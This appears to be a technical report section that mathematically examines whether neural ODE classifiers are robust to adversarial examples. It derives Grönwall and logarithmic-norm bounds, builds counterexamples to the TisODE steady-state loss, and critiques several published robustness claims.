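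This restriction supports a better argument than the one about neighbours. The final classifier of an ODENet calculates each score as a linear function of the end state, so the end states that receive a given class form a convex region. Running an exact flow backwards turns this into a connected region without holes. So among the feature vectors that enter the block, no isolated pocket of "car" can lie inside the region for "dog". An unconstrained network may have such pockets, and adversarial examples could lie in them, close to correctly classified inputs.

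This still sets no minimum distance between an input and the nearest point of another class. A region can be connected and have no holes, yet have thin strips that extend deep into neighbouring regions, like the crack in the ring. Yan and colleagues also provide no evidence that the CNNs in their comparison fail because of isolated pockets.

The argument is even weaker for images, because it applies only to the full space of feature vectors. In the MNIST network, the extractor turns 784 pixel values into a 64-channel feature map with many more values. The features of actual images fill only a thin part of this space, and pockets can exist within that part even if the full space has none. The spare dimensions can play the same role as the added zeros in the construction by Zhang and colleagues.

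Non-crossing may even make robust solutions harder to reach when the dynamics are time-invariant. *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* explains that, in two or more dimensions, such flows can still bring any finite set of distinct points close to distinct targets, so they can pull two nearby points far apart. Moving whole regions is harder, as in the checkerboard task, because one region cannot pass through the space where another started. A robust classifier needs to move whole neighbourhoods of its inputs together, but a convenient choice of targets may avoid this difficulty, since each class only has to end up on the correct side of a boundary.

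## Bounding how far nearby inputs can separate

Showing robustness requires a bound on how far apart two trajectories can be at time T. The non-crossing theorem assumes that f has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and by Grönwall's inequality this assumption also gives such a bound.

Take two trajectories z₁ and z₂ with different starting points. Let u(t) = z₁(t) − z₂(t) be the difference between them and d(t) the length of u(t), which is the distance between the two states. The bound takes five steps:

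1. The difference changes at the rate u′ = f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t).
2. Differentiating d² = u · u gives d · d′ = u · (f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t)).
3. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and the length of f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t) is at most Ld. So d · d′ ≤ Ld², and dividing by d gives d′ ≤ Ld.
4. The product d(t) · e^(−Lt) has the derivative (d′ − Ld) · e^(−Lt). By step 3 this is never positive, so the product never increases.
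5. At time T the product is therefore at most its value at time 0, which gives d(T) ≤ e^(LT) · d(0).

To get a limit on the other side, start from the two end states and solve the equation backwards to time 0. This changes the sign of f but not L, so the same steps give d(0) ≤ e^(LT) · d(T). Together, the two results confine the amplification factor:

e^(−LT) ≤ d(T) / d(0) ≤ e^(LT)

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) lists e^(LT) as a bound for both the flow map and its inverse. It also gets the bound for the inverse by reversing the equation.

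Non-crossing implies only that d(T) is not zero, and therefore that the amplification factor is positive. This is weaker than the left-hand inequality, which gives the factor a positive lower bound. Robustness depends on the upper bound in the right-hand inequality, because an attacker needs to move the end state far enough to change the class.

The table gives the range of amplification factors that the two inequalities allow.

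| L | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 0.14 to 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 to 148 | 0.000045 to 22,026 |
| 10 | 0.000045 to 22,026 | 0.000000002 to 485 million |

Suppose the end state has to move by at least 1 unit before the predicted class changes. With L = 1 and T = 1, the upper bound guarantees that changing the features by less than 0.37 won't change the predicted class. With L = 10 and T still 1, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.000045.

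The range for L = 5 and T = 2 is the same as for L = 10 and T = 1, because only the product LT matters. To see why, measure time in units of T by setting w(s) = z(Ts), with s running from 0 to 1. Then

dw/ds = T · f(w, Ts)

The trajectory passes through the same states and ends at the same point, but the integration time is now 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is TL. A short integration time therefore gives no protection if training raises L. Yan and colleagues set T = 1, but in their MNIST network f ends with a normalisation layer and a ReLU. If training doubles that layer's learned scale and shift, f doubles everywhere, with the same effect as doubling T.

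The lower bound can also be too small to matter on a computer. Two states near 1 that start 0.01 apart end about 0.00000000002 apart if the factor is e^(−20), and a 32-bit number cannot represent a difference that small near 1. The computed trajectories then meet even though the exact ones do not. Behrmann and colleagues found a related failure in GLOW, the invertible network that Pope and colleagues attacked. They passed images of random noise forwards and then backwards through a GLOW model trained on CIFAR-10, and the reconstruction error was infinite for every image.

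### Three flows with the same Lipschitz constant

Three flows in the plane show how much the separation between nearby inputs can vary within the bound. Each flow is time-invariant, with L = 5 and T = 1, and its trajectories never cross.

| Flow | f(x, y) | Amplification factor | Final distance of inputs 0.1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | (5x, 5y) | 148 | 14.8 |
| Rotation | (−5y, 5x) | 1 | 0.1 |
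| Contraction | (−5x, −5y) | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |

The expansion reaches the upper bound and the contraction reaches the lower bound. The rotation turns the plane by 5 radians and leaves every distance unchanged.

A large e^(LT) is not evidence that a particular network amplifies perturbations, since an upper bound of 148 is compatible with an actual factor of 1 or 0.0067. But non-crossing does not imply robustness. L and T already limit the factor to e^(LT), and learning that the trajectories do not cross cannot lower this limit, because the expansion reaches it without any crossings. If a neural ODE is robust, the reason must be a property that the contraction has and the expansion lacks.

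### The bound for residual networks

Residual networks have a bound of the same kind. As noted earlier, one Euler step multiplies the distance d between two states by at most 1 + hL, since it adds at most hLd. N steps therefore multiply the distance by at most (1 + hL)^N. Since 1 + x ≤ e^x for every x,

(1 + hL)^N ≤ e^(NhL) = e^(LT), where T = Nh.

With L = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 6 for one step, 57.7 for ten steps, 131.5 for a hundred steps and 148.4 for the exact flow. The dynamics f(z) = 5z attain all four values. For a given f and T, smaller steps therefore weaken the guarantee, and the continuous model's guarantee is no better than the residual network's.

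Yan and colleagues claimed that CNNs lack the kind of bound they derived from neighbouring trajectories. In their main MNIST comparison, the CNN has one ordinary residual block where the ODENet takes ten Euler steps of 0.1. If f had the same L in both networks, the CNN's block would amplify distances by at most 1 + L, and the ODENet's by at most (1 + 0.1L)^10, which is never smaller than 1 + L.

The order reverses in an additional experiment, in which Yan and colleagues gave both networks 20 evaluations of f. The CNN had 20 residual blocks with shared weights, and the ODENet took 20 steps of size 0.05. With L = 1, the bounds would be 2^20 (about a million) for the CNN and 1.05^20 (about 2.65) for the ODENet. The difference comes from multiplying f by 0.05, which a residual network could also do. Each network learns its own L, so these figures do not show which trained network amplifies perturbations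 more.

### A sharper bound from the logarithmic norm

The three flows have the same L because L does not depend on whether differences in velocity push two states apart or together. Step 3 of the derivation removed this information by replacing the dot product u · (f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t)) with a product of lengths.

Keeping the dot product gives a sharper bound. Let J be the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to z. The difference between the two velocities equals J̄u, where J̄ is the average of J along the straight line between the two states. J̄ is the sum of a symmetric part, (J̄ + J̄ᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J̄ − J̄ᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part maps u to a vector perpendicular to u, so it contributes nothing to the dot product. The symmetric part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times d².

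The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian is called the logarithmic norm. Let μ be its upper limit over all states and times. Step 3 then becomes d′ ≤ μd, and steps 4 and 5 work as before:

d(T) ≤ e^(μT) · d(0)

This bound is never worse than e^(LT), because μ is at most L. When μ is negative, the dynamics are contractive, meaning that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at all times. De Marinis and colleagues use e^(μT) as the target when they correct the weights of a neural ODE. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) proves the inequality behind a matching lower bound. If the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is never below m, the amplification factor is at least e^(mT).

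For the three flows, the two bounds coincide and give the exact factor. The Jacobian of the expansion is 5 times the identity matrix, so m = μ = 5 and the factor is e^5. The Jacobian of the rotation has a symmetric part of zero, so m = μ = 0 and the factor is 1. For the contraction, m = μ = −5 and the factor is e^(−5).

The bounds generally differ. Consider f(x, y) = (−x + 10y, −y). Both eigenvalues of its Jacobian are −1, and every trajectory eventually decays to zero. But at T = 1, two inputs that started 0.1 apart in the y-direction are about 0.37 apart, because the y-coordinate feeds into the x-coordinate before it decays. The logarithmic norm is 4, so the bound e^(μT) is about 55, while e^(LT) is about 24,000. The distance between two inputs actually grows by a factor of at most about 3.7, well below even the sharper bound.

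The eigenvalues of the Jacobian itself can therefore be misleading. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) rely on them in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, in the stability proof for SONet, a neural ODE classifier they designed to be robust. Without its activation function and a small damping term, each SONet block would be a high-dimensional rotation, which preserves length. For the full block, they show that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts and conclude that the length of the state can never grow.

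A small example contradicts this conclusion. Let σ be a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1, and take

dx/dt = σ(−10y), dy/dt = σ(10x)

From (1, 0), the x-coordinate falls slowly while the y-coordinate rises quickly. The state reaches (0, 3.16) at about t = 0.5, so its length has more than tripled, and a sufficiently small damping term barely changes this. Doubling the starting point doubles the end point, so differences between inputs along the x-axis grow by the same factor. The state later shrinks again instead of growing without limit, but the network outputs the state at time T, which may be when the stretching is greatest.

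The logarithmic norm also describes the exact flow, while an ODENet takes finite steps. De Marinis and colleagues define the logarithmic norm μ of a matrix A as the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero, where I is the identity matrix. This is the rate at which a vanishingly small Euler step stretches distances, and a step of 0.1 may behave differently. In the rotation above, μ = 0, but each Euler step of 0.1 multiplies distances by about 1.118 because it follows a straight line and leaves the circle. After ten steps the factor is 3.05. The Euler network for f(z) = −25z also enlarges distances, as shown earlier, although μ = −25.

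A small μ restricts the neural ODE block but not necessarily the whole classifier. De Marinis and colleagues prove that networks made of a linear layer, a neural ODE and another linear layer can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if only the block's amplification is limited. The linear layers can stretch distances instead. This is no longer possible if the norms of the linear layers are also fixed. For example, a network whose three parts together amplify distances by at most 5 cannot closely approximate the function 10x.

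### Why L is hard to use for an ODENet

Yan and colleagues state the Grönwall bound in an appendix, but they turned to TisODE because they found L very difficult to bound directly. As a result, they never give a numerical value of e^(LT) for an ODENet.

The group normalisation in f is one reason for their difficulty. Such a layer stretches a small change by at most 1/√(v + η), where v is the variance of a group of features and η is the small constant in the layer's denominator. With PyTorch's default η, this bound is about 1 if the group's standard deviation is 1 and about 95 if it is 0.01. The bound reaches 1/√η, the factor of 316 mentioned earlier, only if all the features in the group are equal. These figures are this report's calculations from the layer's formula, not measurements of a trained network.

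In the MNIST network, f contains two such layers, each after a convolution. If the convolutions and learned scales do not stretch anything themselves, multiplying the worst cases of the two layers gives a limit on L of 100,000. With T = 1, the resulting bound is e^(100,000), which has more than 43,000 digits. It holds for every state, including nearly uniform feature maps that may never occur when the network processes images. Behrmann and colleagues caution that Lipschitz bounds for deep networks are often loose because they multiply the bounds of individual layers. They use such bounds to compare architectures, not to predict how a trained network behaves.

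Normalisation also limits the distance directly. A normalised feature map with n values has length at most √n, before the learned scale and shift. With 10,000 values, a scale of 1 and no shift, f therefore has length at most 100. The distance between two trajectories can grow by at most 200 between time 0 and T = 1, however large L is. But this limit would allow a perturbation of length 0.01 to grow 20,000-fold.

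The bound becomes more useful if it covers only the states near the trajectories of actual inputs, or if it uses μ in place of L. For simple dynamics, μ can be bounded. De Marinis and colleagues report an upper limit of about 4.65 for a one-layer neural ODE trained on MNIST, which allows the distance between trajectories to grow by a factor of about 105.

### Chu and colleagues' argument from a "weaker upper bound"

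Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, argue without using non-crossing that neural ODEs are naturally robust. They derive the bound (1 + hL)^N ≤ e^(LT) for Euler's method and state it for step sizes h that approach zero. Residual networks have h = 1, which they say "destroys the upper bound". Neural ODEs use solvers that adapt the step size to a chosen error tolerance, which is supposed to leave them with a "weaker upper bound".

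The derivation does not support this contrast. No step in it requires h to be small, and with h = 1 it gives the bound (1 + L)^N for a residual network with N blocks. Chu and colleagues also write that ReLUs break the continuity their theorem assumes, but the ReLU is continuous, and its corner at zero does not matter here.

They do not derive the weaker bound for adaptive solvers either. An adaptive solver compares two approximations of the same trajectory and takes smaller steps if they disagree. This keeps the computed trajectory close to the exact one, but it does not bring two different trajectories closer together. If each computed end point is within τ of the exact one, the computed end points are at most e^(LT) · d(0) + 2τ apart, which is a looser bound than the one for exact trajectories.

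In their conclusion, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on the Lipschitz constant L and not on h. They report no value of L, and their integration times (T = 100 for MNIST and T = 500 for CIFAR-10) are so long that the bound is small only if L is very small. To keep e^(LT) below 10, L would have to be below 0.023 for the MNIST network and below 0.0046 for the CIFAR-10 network. If L were 1, e^(LT) for the CIFAR-10 network would be about 10^217.

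One of their own experiments also counts against the explanation. They trained 11 versions of ResNet56, a residual network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-10, with step sizes from 1 down to 10^(−10), and tested them on FGSM images made for a different network. The networks showed no obvious robustness at any step size, although smaller steps should have helped if h = 1 were the main cause of fragility. Those with the smallest steps were also hard to train. Since the number of blocks N stayed the same, smaller steps also reduced T = Nh, which would have lowered e^(LT) for a fixed L.

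Their main test compares neural ODEs with ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. The budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | ResNet50 | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 89.60 | 69.94 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 59.15 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 20/255 | 0 | 49.53 |
| MNIST, no attack | 99.33 | 99.05 |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.5 | 9.75 | 97.48 |
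| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 75.23 |

The MNIST figures cannot reflect actual robustness. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can set every pixel of every image to 0.5, turning all the images into the same grey square. Any classifier then gives the same answer for all of them, and the most common digit makes up only about 11% of the MNIST test set. Accuracy against the best possible attack therefore cannot exceed about 11%. The reported accuracies of 97.48% and 75.23% show that FGSM and PGD failed to find perturbations that exist.

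This may be because the networks used DOPRI5, an adaptive solver. Huang and colleagues found that such solvers can mask the gradients that PGD follows. Chu and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients and uses only the network's predictions. It had almost no effect on the MNIST network within 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, however, they concede that the neural ODE seems to fail as well, and it did better than ResNet50 only at budgets above 33/255.

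Two years later, most of the same group reported much weaker results. In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested a neural ODE with T = 500 and the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as in the earlier paper, 69.94%. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 25.07%, compared with 59.15% in the earlier paper. The later attack took 10 steps of 1/255 and did more damage than the earlier one, which took 40 steps of 0.01. The later paper does not discuss the discrepancy. It also reports that neural ODEs with T = 1 and T = 100 were less robust than residual networks with ordinary training.

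Chu and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the long integration time. They reject masked gradients as the explanation because the networks with T = 1 were not robust, but a solver may mask gradients more at T = 500, where it follows a much longer trajectory. The Grönwall bound cannot explain a benefit from longer integration, since e^(LT) grows with T. A negative μ could, because e^(μT) then shrinks as T grows, but Chu and colleagues report no estimate of μ.

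## Testing time-invariance and the steady-state loss of TisODE

Yan and colleagues designed TisODE to keep nearby trajectories together without needing a value for L. They suppose that the perturbed starting point is a state the original trajectory reaches a moment later. The perturbed trajectory then follows the same path, slightly ahead of the original, so both outputs lie on that path. If the state hardly moves along it after time T, the outputs are close together.

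Let z₁(t) be the trajectory of dz/dt = f(z) that starts at the features of a training image, and let T′ be a time between 0 and T. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Start a second trajectory z̃₁ at the state z₁(T′). The shifted path z₁(t + T′) solves the same equation from the same starting point. Since there is only one such solution, z̃₁(t) = z₁(t + T′) for every t ≥ 0.
2. At time T, the two outputs therefore differ by z₁(T + T′) − z₁(T). This is how far the original trajectory moves between T and T + T′.
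3. That movement is the integral of the velocity f(z₁(t)) from T to T + T′. Replacing each component of f with its absolute value cannot make the integral shorter, and neither can extending it to 2T.

The result is

‖z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)‖ ≤ ‖∫ |f(z₁(t))| dt‖, integrating from t = T to t = 2T.

Step 1 needs time-invariance. If f depends on t, the two trajectories can move differently from the same state, because the first reaches it at time T′ and the second starts there at time 0. For example, under dz/dt = 1 − 2t, the trajectory from 0 reaches 0.09 at t = 0.1. If the shift were valid, a trajectory starting at 0.09 would be at −0.11 when t = 1, but it is back at 0.09.

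For each image, the right-hand side of the inequality depends only on that image's own trajectory, so one can compute it without running an attack. Yan and colleagues add it up over the N training images and call the sum the steady-state loss:

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖∫ |f(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, again integrating from T to 2T.

They add this to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. The name comes from dynamical systems theory, where a stable system settles over time at a fixed point, called its steady state.

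### Computing the loss during training

An ODENet stops at time T, but training a TisODE requires following each trajectory to 2T. With T = 1 and Euler steps of 0.1, ten steps produce the state z(T) that the final classifier uses, and ten more cover the interval from T to 2T. Yan and colleagues do not state how they approximate the integral. The simplest way with their solver is to take the absolute value of each component of f at each of the last ten steps, multiply by 0.1, sum the results and take the length of the resulting vector. Automatic differentiation then passes the gradient back through all 20 steps. This roughly doubles the block's work in training, but the trained classifier can still stop at T.

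Because of the absolute values, the loss measures the total distance that each feature travels, even if it later returns. Suppose one feature rises by 0.03 after T and then falls back to its starting value, while another rises by 0.04. The state ends 0.04 from where it was at T, but the loss is √(0.06² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.072.

In the MNIST network, f ends with a ReLU, according to the layers that Yan and colleagues list in their appendix. The components of f therefore cannot be negative, so each feature can only rise or stay constant, and the loss for an image equals the distance between z(T) and z(2T).

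With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is fairly mild. If an image's state moves by 1 unit after T, the penalty increases by 0.1. An image whose correct class receives a probability of about 90% contributes the same amount to the usual classification loss. (This assumes that training adds up both losses over the images in the same way.)

The loss also depends on the scale of the features. If all features and velocities become 100 times smaller while the weights of the final linear layer become 100 times larger, the scores stay the same but the steady-state loss falls by a factor of 100. Weight decay discourages the larger weights but doesn't rule them out. A loss of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the end state must move to change the predicted class. Yan and colleagues report neither this distance nor the value of the loss in any trained network.

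### Which perturbed features the inequality covers

The inequality holds for starting points that lie on the sample's own trajectory. Yan and colleagues explicitly define this set as the states z₁(t), for t between 0 and T, that are within a small distance ε of z₁(0). For these points, a small loss keeps the outputs close to z₁(T). But this does not show that the model is robust, because an attacker can choose a starting point outside this set.

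The set is a piece of a curve in a feature space with thousands of dimensions. In the MNIST network, the first convolution has 3 × 3 filters and the second has 4 × 4 filters with a stride of 2. Without padding, they reduce a 28 × 28 image to 26 × 26 and then to 12 × 12, so with 64 channels the feature map has 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 values. The appendix does not mention padding, and padding each convolution by one pixel would give 64 × 14 × 14 = 12,544. So the dimension d is at least 9,216, and the inequality covers one direction out of d.

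For a short head start T′, one can calculate what happens in that direction. The starting point shifts by about T′ times the initial speed ‖f(z(0))‖, and the output shifts by about T′ times the final speed ‖f(z(T))‖. The amplification factor for a tiny shift along the trajectory is therefore

‖f(z(T))‖ / ‖f(z(0))‖.

A small steady-state loss keeps the numerator of this fraction small, but it doesn't limit the amplification in the other d − 1 directions. When d is 9,216, a random perturbation has only about 1/96 of its length along any given direction, so nearly all of it lies in the directions that the loss doesn't constrain. An adversarial perturbation can lie entirely in those directions.

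Even in that one direction, the inequality covers only half of the possible shifts, since it requires the perturbed feature to lie ahead of the sample on the trajectory. The feature may also lie behind the sample, at a state from which the trajectory would reach z(0) a time T′ later. Its output is then z(T − T′), and the distance between this output and z(T) depends on movement before T, which the loss does not include.

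For MNIST, the inequality may not cover any perturbed images. Since the network's feature maps have far more values than its images, the features of all possible images fill only a thin part of the feature space. A trajectory that starts in this part will usually leave it immediately. Its later states are then not the features of any image, so an attacker who can only change pixels could not produce them. This argument does not apply to the ImgNet10 network, whose feature maps have fewer values than its images.

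Using Grönwall's inequality to extend the argument to starting points beside the curve would require L, the constant that TisODE was supposed to make unnecessary. If a starting point is at distance η from a covered state, the inequality bounds the distance between their outputs by e^(LT) · η.

### A flow that does nothing

The simplest counterexample, from Kang and colleagues, is f = 0. Every state then stays where it is, so the block returns its input unchanged. The dynamics are time-invariant, different trajectories never meet, and the steady-state loss is zero, its minimum, but the block does not reduce any perturbation.

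Kang and colleagues describe the identity map as not robust to input perturbations, which is slightly too strong as a statement about the block alone. Its amplification factor is exactly 1, so it neither shrinks nor amplifies a perturbation. The whole network is exactly as robust as a smaller one in which the extractor feeds directly into the final classifier, so a change of a few brightness levels that fools the smaller network also fools the TisODE.

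The example also shows a weakness in the inequality. When f = 0, the loss is as low as possible, but the sample's trajectory is a single point, so the inequality covers no starting point other than the unperturbed features. Slow flows have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a nearly stationary state has a very short trajectory.

The classification loss may be lower when the block transforms its input, so training need not end at f = 0. But the steady-state loss itself doesn't favour a flow that damps perturbations over one that leaves them unchanged.

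### A sideways perturbation

A block can also have a small steady-state loss and amplify perturbations strongly. Take a state with two features and the dynamics

dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y, with T = 1.

The sample starts at (1, 0) and moves along the x-axis towards the origin. It reaches (0.0067, 0) at time 1 and (0.00005, 0) at time 2, so its steady-state loss is about 0.0067.

The inequality covers starting points further along the x-axis. For example, the sample reaches (0.905, 0) after 0.02 units of time. A trajectory that starts there starts 0.095 from the sample and ends 0.0006 from its output, so the block is very robust in this direction.

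Shifting the sample sideways by 0.01, to (1, 0.01), moves the output by 1.48 because the second feature grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. With ten Euler steps of 0.1, the output moves by 0.58, which is still much more than the shift. The steady-state loss of the unshifted sample does not measure this growth because y is exactly 0 along its whole trajectory.

This example requires y to be exactly 0, which would hardly ever be true of real features. If y starts at 0.01, it grows from 1.48 at time 1 to 220 at time 2, giving a steady-state loss of about 219, so training would probably change these dynamics. In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues also trained TisODE on images with added Gaussian noise, and if they applied the loss to those images too, it would have covered some starting points away from the original trajectories. The example still proves that the loss at a sample doesn't bound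 the effect of a sideways perturbation, but this particular flow could have a high loss on a training set with varied features.

### Neighbours that settle in different places

The next example is harder to dismiss, because every trajectory apart from those extremely close to the boundary has a small steady-state loss. The state is a single number z that follows

dz/dt = 10(z − z³), with T = 1.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. A state between 0 and 1 moves up towards 1, and a state between −1 and 0 moves down towards −1. Trajectories that start at −0.01 and 0.01 therefore end near −1 and 1. Trajectories never cross, since f is Lipschitz on every bounded region and these states stay between −1 and 1.

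The two states start 0.02 apart. The distance between them grows to about 0.15 at t = 0.2, 1.66 at t = 0.5 and 2.00 at t = 1. Each state then moves by only 0.00001 between t = 1 and t = 2, so each trajectory has a steady-state loss of about 0.00001. If the final classifier assigns positive states to "dog" and negative ones to "car", a perturbation of 0.02 changes the class.

Neighbouring trajectories separate before T, and the loss measures movement only after T. A low loss shows that a trajectory has come to rest, but its neighbours can settle in different places. In this example, they settle so quickly because the flow drives them apart so fast.

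The inequality still holds here. The sample that starts at 0.01 later passes through every state up to almost 1, and a trajectory starting from any of these states also ends near 1. But the sample never reaches −0.01, which is behind it and on the other side of the resting point at 0. So the argument can fail to cover half of the nearby starting points even in one dimension, where the trajectory fills an interval.

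A network with ten Euler steps also separates the two starting points. For this f, though, the computed states keep jumping between about 0.98 and 1.02 (or the corresponding negative values), so a loss that adds up the ten steps after T would be about 0.34. The following flow avoids this problem:

dz/dt = 10 · max(0, z(1 − z))

Like the f in the MNIST network, this f is never negative, and it has a Lipschitz constant of 10 over the whole line. The state that starts at −0.01 does not move. For the state that starts at 0.01, each Euler step of 0.1 squares the distance to 1, so ten steps reduce that distance from 0.99 to 0.99^1024 ≈ 0.00003. The two states are then about 1.01 apart, and their steady-state losses are 0 and 0.00003. The counterexample therefore doesn't depend on exact solutions, negative velocities or the unbounded slope of z³.

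### Can training keep samples away from the boundary?

A defender of TisODE can reply that these starting points were chosen to be unusually close to the boundary at 0. Training also includes the classification loss, which may push the features of different classes far apart. If all dogs started above 0.5 and all cars below −0.5, a perturbation of 0.02 would not change any prediction. Training may well produce this separation, but a low steady-state loss is not evidence that it has.

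To see why, we can replace the 10 in the first equation with a speed c, so that dz/dt = c(z − z³). The table gives the steady-state loss for starting points at three distances from the boundary. Its last row gives the amplification factor for a tiny perturbation to a starting point on the boundary.

| | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for a start at 0.1 | 0.0022 | 0.0000001 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
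| Loss for a start at 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.00001 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| Loss for a start at 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.001 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| Amplification at 0 | 148 | 22,026 | 485 million |

At a fixed speed c, the loss is lower for samples farther from the boundary, which partly supports the defender's reply. But training can also reduce the loss by increasing c. At c = 5, a sample at 0.01 has a loss of 0.17. Doubling c reduces this to 0.00001 without moving the sample farther from the boundary. It also makes perturbations near the boundary grow about 150 times as much.

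Increasing the distance barely lowers the steady-state loss once the flow is fast. At c = 10, increasing a sample's distance from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers its loss by about 0.00001, or about a millionth after multiplying by the weight of 0.1. Any pressure to move samples that far would have to come from the classification loss.

Training with noise can create such pressure. If a noisy copy of a dog image lands below 0, the network labels it a car, and the classification loss rises. But this pressure comes from the noise, which one can also add to the training images of an ordinary CNN. Random noise also rarely points in the directions an attacker would choose, so the noisy copies may never reach a boundary that is close to the original image.

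The steady-state loss does limit the effect of changing the integration time. If the state hardly moves between T and 2T, the network gives nearly the same output whether the solver stops at T, 1.2T or 2T. This is useful, but an attacker who changes pixels does not change the integration time.

### Turning time into a coordinate

Removing t from the dynamics does not limit growth either. The expansion f(x, y) = (5x, 5y) is time-invariant and multiplies all distances by 148. In fact, one can rewrite any time-dependent system as a time-invariant one. Given dz/dt = f(z, t), add a coordinate s that starts at 0 and follows

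ds/dt = 1, dz/dt = f(z, s).

Since s always equals t, z follows the same trajectory as before. The right-hand sides now depend only on the enlarged state, so the enlarged system is time-invariant. If the original system amplifies differences in z, the enlarged system does too.

The equation dz/dt = 10tz multiplies the distance between two starting points by e⁵ ≈ 148 by time 1. Replacing t with a state variable s that starts at 0 makes the system time-invariant (ds/dt = 1, dz/dt = 10sz), but inputs that differ only in z still separate by the same factor. An ODENet already stores t in an extra channel, which TisODE removes, but a network with spare features could learn to track time in one of them.

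A clock that keeps running does add to the steady-state loss, because s moves by 1 between T = 1 and 2T. But the clock can stop. This makes it possible to extend the construction by Zhang and colleagues, which copies any trained classifier F into a neural ODE, so that the copy also has a small steady-state loss. The state consists of the image x, the scores y and the clock s, with y and s starting at 0:

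dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = g(s) · F(x), ds/dt = g(s)

The function g equals 1 until s = 0.9, falls in a straight line to 0 at s = 1, and stays at 0 after that. A network that takes Euler steps of 0.1 does the following:

1. In each of the first ten steps, g(s) is 1. The step adds 0.1 to s and 0.1 · F(x) to y.
2. After ten steps, s = 1 and y = F(x). A linear layer that reads off y therefore returns the original network's scores.
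3. From then on g(s) is 0, so nothing moves between T and 2T. The steady-state loss is exactly zero for every image.

The exact solution differs slightly because the clock slows down gradually after 0.9. At time 1 it has reached about 0.963, and y is 0.963 · F(x). All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the same class still has the highest score. The movement after T is at most 0.037 in s and 0.037 · F(x) in y, and a steeper fall in g makes it as small as one likes.

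As in the original construction, the exact trajectories do not cross if F is Lipschitz, and any perturbation that makes F misclassify an input also makes the copy misclassify it. A steady-state loss, however low, therefore cannot guarantee robustness by itself.

Like the original, this construction does not model what training would produce. Yan and colleagues could still be right that training TisODE tends to produce more robust networks, and they report higher accuracy under attack than for ODENets. But the inequality does not imply that training has this tendency.

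### The stable equilibrium that TisODE does not require

According to Kang and colleagues, TisODE lacks any condition that places the features near a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state z* with f(z*) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. In the textbook definition, an equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable if trajectories stay as close to it as one wants, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it.

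Kang and colleagues use the term in the stronger sense, calling an equilibrium z* Lyapunov-stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f at z* have negative real parts. For some distance δ, every trajectory that starts within δ of z* then converges to z*. If an image's features are at z* and an attacker moves them by less than δ, the perturbation fades, and after a long enough time T the output is almost the same as before. Kang and colleagues compare this to a noise filter.

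When f = 0, every state is an equilibrium, but each is stable only in the weaker sense, since a perturbed state stays exactly as far away as it started. The Jacobian is zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero too.

The other examples also violate the condition. In the sideways example, the only equilibrium is the origin, where the eigenvalues are −5 and 5, so perturbations shrink in one direction and grow in the other. In the flow dz/dt = 10(z − z³), the starting points −0.01 and 0.01 are near the equilibrium at 0, where the slope of f is 10 and perturbations grow, although the flow also has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, where the slope is −20.

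To satisfy their condition, Kang and colleagues train a network called SODEF, short for stable neural ODE for defending against adversarial attacks. They impose three constraints, averaged over the features z(0) that enter the block:

- The velocity f(z(0)) must be small, so that features start near an equilibrium.
- The diagonal entries of the Jacobian at z(0) must be negative.
- In each row of the Jacobian, the diagonal entry must be larger in absolute value than all the other entries in that row combined.

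For a single matrix, the last two conditions ensure that all eigenvalues have negative real parts. Kang and colleagues write that TisODE includes only a constraint similar to the first condition. The similarity is limited because SODEF penalises velocity at the start of the trajectory, while TisODE penalises it after the end. A TisODE can therefore have features that start far from any equilibrium, move quickly past a boundary and come to rest later, which SODEF directly discourages.

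One of their results shows that zero velocity and damping can conflict. If the features fill an open region of the feature space, no continuous f can make almost every point in that region a stable equilibrium. Such an f would be zero throughout the region, and so would its Jacobian, so nearby states would not move towards each other. The states around a stable equilibrium must move, so reducing the velocity of every feature to zero is the wrong goal.

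If the layers in the MNIST version of TisODE are as Yan and colleagues list them, the final ReLU prevents any component of f from being negative, so no feature can decrease. If an attacker raises one feature of an equilibrium state by 0.1, the flow can leave that feature where it is or push it higher, but cannot bring it back. This block therefore cannot have an equilibrium that attracts all nearby states, whatever its weights and however low its steady-state loss. It can still damp some perturbations, for example when two states below the same resting value both rise towards it.

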